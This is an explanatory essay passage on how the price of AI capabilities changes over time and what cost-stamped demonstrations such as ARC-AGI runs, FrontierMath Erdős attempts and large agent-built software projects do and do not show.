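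Even so, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord considers this moderate evidence that part of the trend in time horizons comes from spending that cannot keep growing. If so, AI systems will be able to do certain tasks before they can do them at a reasonable price, and this delay will grow as the tasks get longer.

### Larger tasks or more expensive work?

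Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes this reading of the rising bills. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more compute because it is doing more work, or because it needs more compute for the same work. If a new model does tasks four times as long for four times the money, AI labor has not become more expensive relative to human labor, but it has if those tasks cost sixteen times as much.

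Ord's hourly cost already allows for longer tasks, so this distinction alone doesn't refute him. The disagreement is about which kind of increase has produced most of the recent progress. Redwood Research suspects that in 2025 models mostly became able to do longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost, but the curves in its essay illustrate the idea with made-up data. A commenter on the essay suggested testing this by checking whether the cost of an attempt doubles faster than the time horizon does.

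A later analysis reports that frontier models attempt tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Since half of the attempts fail, each success would cost about 6 percent of the human price, not including the cost of checking the work. If these figures are right, cost adds little to the delay caused by the models' limited abilities. The figures are far below Ord's figure for o3, but he studied older models and some of the prices he used were doubtful, so the difference doesn't show how much costs have fallen.

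### The price of last year's ability

Ord looked only at models that were among the best when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this misses how quickly the same capability becomes cheaper afterwards. Developers train smaller models to do what larger ones did, teach models to reason in fewer words, and find ways to run them with less computation. Newer chips also do more work for the same money.

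Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting matched that score with about 5 million, roughly a ninth as many. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

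Epoch AI's rough estimate for fixed abilities in general is that the cost falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, something that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The system that writes the $50,000 stock program would then match the $5,000 programmer after one year. At the slower rate it would take about 17 months. The general formula is:

years until affordable = log(first price ÷ affordable price) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

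At Ord's highest figures for o3, a success cost about $700 for each hour of human work, nearly six times the engineer's rate. Even that cost would drop below the engineer's rate in 9 to 13 months if it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

But Ord could be right that the wait will grow. Suppose the starting price of new capabilities, as a multiple of the human price, triples each year. Each year's newest capability would then take about six to eight months longer to become affordable than the previous year's, even though every existing capability was getting cheaper. If new capabilities instead appear at 3 percent of the human price, nobody has to wait. Whether the wait grows therefore depends on a capability's price when it first appears, as well as on how fast that price falls later.

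Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in cost might slow. A model below a certain size may be unable to do difficult work, however well its developer trains it. Small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so a saving measured on a benchmark may be larger than the saving on a real job.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Epoch AI called its estimate very rough, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached similar figures with much more data in *The Price of Progress*. They used archived web pages to recover prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. Their measure includes the cost of long reasoning, which can make a model expensive to use even if its tokens are cheap.

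They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Their main analysis left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since buyers would have little reason to choose it. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only 19 models. When they included all models, the cost fell more slowly.

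On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest range. This supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord, because the price of abilities that are new and expensive today may fall fastest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This is consistent with falling prices for a given score because the best model changes. Suppose the leading model costs $100 to run on a test. A year later, another model gets the same score for $15, while the new leader gets a higher score for $400. A company satisfied with the old score saves 85 percent, while one that always wants the best model pays four times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half the improvement on GPQA over time was associated with higher spending on running the models.

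Forecasters need to know why prices are falling. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a fall of about 3 times a year to better methods. Some of the remaining fall came from competition between sellers, which cannot keep lowering prices at the same rate once profit margins are thin. A chip shortage, like the one that has recently raised chip rents, can also push prices up while methods are still improving.

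### Why other estimates are lower

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that token prices fell much more slowly. Zhu combined more than 21,000 listed prices with a scale of ability based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the listed prices of existing models fell only about 7 percent a year. But developers kept releasing better models at similar prices, so tracking only existing models misses most of the improvement. Zhu estimates that the price at a fixed level of ability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent.

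A fall of 40 percent is a factor of only 1.7. Zhu's main estimate is lower partly because it describes the prices of all models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on the ones that offer the most for the money. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, and its price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level.

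Another difference is that a price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose almost threefold while the cost of reaching the score fell threefold. The studies also cover different months. Zhu finds that half of the total fall happened in February and September 2025, when new models entered the data, and finds no clear fall from January to July 2026.

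Epoch AI published an even higher estimate in September 2026, that the cost falls by a factor of 13 each year. According to Zhu, the estimate goes back to 2023 and follows the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, including the choice of how long a model reasons.

| What the estimate follows | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to a fixed level of performance (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 13 times |
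| Cost of a fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Price per token at fixed ability, all models (Zhu) | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Price per token of the same models (Zhu) | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07 times |

The first two rows are relevant to someone who wants a particular job done and can use any model, and the third to an economist who wants to know how prices are changing across the market.

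Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which would be closer to the cost per success. The three attempts all end in July 2026 but start in different months and use different methods, and their results differ on whether the price rose or fell.

| Start of series | Estimated yearly change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Up 36% | Down 46% to up 326% |
| September 2025 | Up 120% | Down 15% to up 475% |
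| March 2026 | Down 38% | Down 77% to up 86% |

Every interval includes both a rise and a fall, so the data can't show which occurred. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that Zhu had each model's token use per task only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so they are not evidence against Epoch AI's estimate.

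### Does price limit use?

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that among businesses that connect their own software to the model, tasks that cost more tended to get more use. This suggests that price was not the main limit on these customers' use, and that they cared more about how well Claude did a task and what the result was worth.

The correlation doesn't show that price is unimportant, because expensive tasks differ from cheap ones in other ways. Suppose Claude can fix a program for $2 and save a company $100, or sort a message for one cent and save it two cents. The company may use Claude mostly for programming, even though programming costs 200 times as much. It might still use Claude more for both tasks if the price fell by half. To measure the effect of price, researchers would have to track how much the same model is used for the same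 task as the price changes.

Data on existing customers also leave out tasks that cost too much for anyone to try. No shop would have bought the $50,000 stock program, so it would not appear in the data. The data cover only what customers pay Anthropic, but a company might avoid a task with a tiny computing bill because checking the results would take too long.

Zhu's data offer weak evidence that buyers pay attention to price. For 56 models sold in 2025 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the price of a fixed level of ability fell about 7-fold a year when every listing counted equally, and about 21-fold a year when the models customers used most counted more. Customers may have been moving toward models that offered more for the money. But the error ranges of the two estimates overlap, and customers of a marketplace that makes it easy to compare models may be unusually sensitive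 to price.

Some large companies have started to limit their spending on AI. According to Costa, Uber gave AI coding agents to about 5,000 engineers and used up its 2026 AI budget by April. It then capped spending on the agents at $1,500 per employee per month. At $120 an hour, $1,500 pays for twelve and a half hours of an engineer's time, so the agents are worth that much if they save each engineer more than about three hours a week. The price didn't stop Uber from adopting the agents, but it did limit use by the heaviest users, some of whom had been spending $2,000 a month.

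## What does a demonstration settle?

A demonstration is a recorded case in which an AI system did something under stated conditions and at a stated cost. If someone has checked the result, one demonstration is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do the thing at all. It also puts an upper limit on the price:

lowest price at which it can be done ≤ price of the demonstration

Mathematicians call this kind of argument an existence proof, because one example shows that something exists. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI uses the term for AI systems' recent contributions to research mathematics and adds that several questions remain open.

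Suppose a company publishes a recording of its AI system planning and booking a complicated trip, using $40 of computing. If the bookings are real, the system can book such a trip for that price. Viewers still don't know how often it fails, whether it could book a different kind of trip, or how much the company's staff helped. They also don't know whether the company could do the same for a million customers at $40 each, since that might take more chips than it can rent at today's price.

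The number of failures can greatly change the price. If the system succeeded on its only attempt, its success rate is probably at least 5 percent, because a less reliable system would succeed less than one time in twenty. But if the company made 200 attempts and published the only one that worked, the success rate may be about half a percent, and the trip cost $8,000 including the failed attempts.

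### A puzzle test and its price

In December 2024, people argued over whether a very expensive success by OpenAI's o3 model counted. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Memory is little help because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle.

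Language models did badly at first, with GPT-3 solving none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solving only 5 percent in 2024. Chollet's explanation was that such models could retrieve and apply memorized patterns but couldn't combine them into a new method for an unfamiliar problem.

Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, tested an unreleased version of o3 on 100 puzzles that it had kept from the public. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7 percent with 6 samples (tries at an answer) per puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle and about 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5 percent.

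OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3, so the cost was uncertain. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first published figure, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at the cheaper setting, but gave no figure for the other setting. The costs that ARC Prize published for the public puzzles imply a price of about $60 per million tokens at first, and about $600 after March 2025, when it switched to the price of another model, o1-pro. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The table applies each price to the number of tokens o3 used on the 100 puzzles.

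| Setting | Score | Cost per puzzle at first price | At March 2025 price | At December 2025 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 samples | 75.7% | $20 | $200 | $27 |
| 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $3,400 | $34,000 | $4,560 |

All three estimates are for the same runs, so only the assumed price changed. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. By the latest estimate, o3's cheaper setting cost about five times as much per puzzle as a person, and its more expensive setting cost about 900 times as much. The more expensive setting solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

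Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, that it had not succeeded by brute force alone, and that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He treated cost as a separate question. He said o3 wasn't economical yet, but he expected such systems to compete with human work on price fairly soon.

Chollet's remaining doubts were mostly about generality. o3 failed some very easy puzzles, and even the more expensive setting left about 9 percent of the public ones unsolved. OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet didn't consider o3 artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Early tests suggested o3 might score below 30 percent on his next set of puzzles,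 on which he expected a smart person to score above 95 percent. Customers never got the version of o3 he had tested, because OpenAI later released a different one.

The objection about price soon stopped applying. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at 52 cents a puzzle, a result ARC Prize verified. Per puzzle, that is about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people and less than one eight-thousandth of what o3's best run cost. Even in December 2024, the cost of o3 was only an upper limit on the price of a good score. Chollet said then that a large group of cheap programs from ARC Prize's public contest could together solve 81 percent of another private set of puzzles.

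ARC Prize went on to harder tests after o3's result, which was consistent with what it had said many times before: passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI. Chollet said he would accept that AGI had arrived when nobody could make tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single demonstration can meet that condition, because each one covers only the tasks in it.

### One model, two scores

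ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, is a set of simple games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on it, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

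With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves as it plays. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record of a long game, so the model can reuse what it has already worked out. The table shows Astra's scores and the total cost of each run at three of its six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
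|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning turned off than with the Standard harness and its reasoning at the maximum, and the run also cost less. Both harnesses are fair, but they test different claims. The higher score is enough to show that some AI system can win these games, because the software is part of the system. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which cited the 99.9 percent score as evidence that Astra had reached the test's ceiling. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It thinks a future AGI should also be able to succeed under those conditions, in which Astra still lost many games.

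Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement.

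Sol's low score had already puzzled OpenAI. In July 2026 the company reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long records had tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. The official score was therefore not the limit of what Sol could do, though OpenAI chose that game as an example and scores on other games may have improved less.

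ARC Prize also gave up its prediction that AI systems would need many more moves than people even when they won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize called this a milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

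### Failures are part of the price

Companies choose which of their results to announce. In a 2026 lecture on AI in mathematics, the mathematician Terence Tao said that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can work out a success rate or an expected price.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's remark and describe a test that avoids the problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance. Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that catalogs more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős. He picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to judge whether a solution was correct. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

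Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. These costs leave out the 66 attempts that failed. At $300 each, the failures bring the total to about $20,300, or a little over $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom think this may still be a modest price for solving an important open problem.

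A pricing error shows how much a result can depend on such limits. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts had therefore cost $545 to $572 each. The testers corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded a $405 disproof of a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931.

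That conjecture is about sets of positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought the largest number in such a set of n numbers could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it can be less than any fixed fraction of 2^n if the set is large enough. Mathematicians would find this proof interesting whatever it cost, but under the rules it was a failure.

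Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once and that all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

| Problem number | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the 1931 conjecture) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
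| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

If Epoch AI had announced only the cheapest solution to each problem, the five solved problems would seem to have cost $1,586 in total. The actual total was about 140 times as high, which works out to $44,000 per solved problem. All fourteen successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, so about 98 percent of the money was spent on attempts that failed.

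How much of that to count depends on what the buyer wants. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at an average of $159, so a buyer who wanted another solution to that problem could expect to get one cheaply. Those results suggest a success rate of at least 61 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But nobody knew beforehand that problem 74 was one of the few Astra could solve. A buyer who wants as many of the 68 problems solved as possible, without knowing which ones Astra can solve, also has to pay for the failed attempts.

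### Two large programs

In two software projects in 2026, AI systems did work that would take people months or years. Each project had a clear price, but an expert also contributed to it.

The first was a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks in early 2026. The computing cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, passed 99 percent of the checks in most standard compiler tests, and could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

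Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left the programming to the agents and put most of his effort into helping them work on their own. He collected high-quality tests and added checks to keep new features from breaking old ones. When all sixteen agents got stuck on the same error in Linux, he set up a comparison with GCC, an established compiler, so that each agent could work on a different part. The $20,000 doesn't include his time or his attempts with earlier Claude models, none of which had produced a compiler that could handle large programs.

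The compiler also had serious defects. It relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and two of its components were still so unreliable that Carlini used GCC's versions in his demonstration video. It failed on some programs, and even with all its optimizations turned on, it produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him comparing it to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team.

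Carlini's result shows that AI agents could write a working C compiler in early 2026 for about $20,000 and some of an expert's time. The compiler isn't worth $20,000 to most programmers, because GCC is better and free. But Carlini wanted to find out what the model could barely do, so that people could prepare for what later models will do reliably.

The second project produced something people use. Bun is a popular program for running and testing JavaScript code, and its developers wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), reports that Claude translated more than 535,000 lines in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies running at once. The computing cost about $165,000 at the prices customers pay. Sumner thinks the translation would have taken three engineers who knew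 the code about a year, and that his team would never have done it by hand.

Sumner did much of the planning. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. He monitored them for most of the 11 days. He also had a test suite that made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents could tell whether the new version behaved like the old one.

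The translation introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team has fixed, and it removed 128 older ones. The $165,000 covers only the work done before Sumner adopted the new code. His team has since done eleven rounds of security review and more testing.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a reason to present the project favorably. But outsiders can check some of his account. He wrote that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had been running on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code.

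In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely compares the $165,000 to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company. By that measure, the computing cost about a third as much as the three engineers would have. Gergely expects that other teams could repeat the process if they have an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. Most would probably spend less, since their projects would be simpler and they could give some of the work to cheaper models.

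Both projects had thorough tests that quickly showed whether the work was right. An agent that breaks something can find out within minutes and try again, so it can make many mistakes and still succeed. The two demonstrations are therefore good evidence about other software with thorough tests, but much weaker evidence about work that only a person can check, such as designing a program for customers who aren't sure what they want.

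### Who did the work?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new system of enzymes in viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a huge collection of DNA sequences for 21 hours. Anthropic's biologists had asked them to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents picked out 3,500 examples, and Anthropic narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

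Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published the work, but for three years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and they had shared key findings with it. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes his worry that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

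Mestre may well have made the discovery first, but that doesn't determine what Claude can do. If Anthropic's statement is correct, its agents independently found in 21 hours something that had taken experts much longer, and Mestre's work doesn't weaken the demonstration. If the training data did include his findings, the agents may only have recognized a pattern that people had already described. Any estimate of what the discovery required would then have to include years of work in Copenhagen.

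Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing its exact prompts, which it left out of its report, and by letting outsiders examine the training data. A researcher could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's group shared its findings. A success would make his explanation much less likely, but a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

The demonstration shows at most that AI agents can pick out a promising pattern in a very large set of data. Anthropic's chief executive suspected that the system they found could be a new mechanism for editing genes, but nobody has yet demonstrated gene editing with it. Scripps News reports that the researchers haven't determined what the sequences do and that no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Outside biologists called the results interesting but preliminary.

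### Why a failure shows less

One success refutes the claim that a system can never do something, but one failure doesn't refute the claim that it can. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent try, then:

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A system with a 26 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual standard ten straight failures rule out only rates above 26 percent. A system with a 2 percent success rate would usually fail all ten tries, but it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. If tries are cheap and a computer can check the results, a system that seems hopeless after ten tries may still be useful.

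More tries don't help with tasks the system always fails. Astra's results on the Erdős problems suggest that it fails some problems only some of the time and others every time. It solved two of the problems in one try out of three, so someone who had tried each once could easily have concluded that Astra couldn't solve them. It never solved most of the others in two to five tries.

Whether a model fails also depends on its budget. Every solution Astra found to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300. A tester who stopped each attempt at $300 would have recorded only failures, however many attempts Astra made. Similarly, o3 solved 12 more puzzles in every hundred when it used 172 times as much computation. The failures at the lower budgets matter to anyone who can't spend more, but they didn't show what the same models could do with a larger budget.

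Sometimes a test requires something that the capability in question doesn't. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Epoch AI therefore warns that a model may find the right argument but fail the Erdős test because it can't finish the translation within the budget.

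Failures can also go out of date quickly. Astra failed in all 172 of its completed attempts at 56 of the Erdős problems. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7 percent. Yet people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had not solved 12 of those 17 in the attempts reported in September. OpenAI solved many of the 17 in October, when it released more than 700 proofs at once.

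Repeated failures are good evidence for a claim as narrow as the test. Astra failed in 66 of 68 attempts, which is a good reason not to expect it to solve a given problem of this kind in Lean for $300. But those failures give little reason to expect the problem to remain unsolved with a larger budget, a better harness or a newer model.
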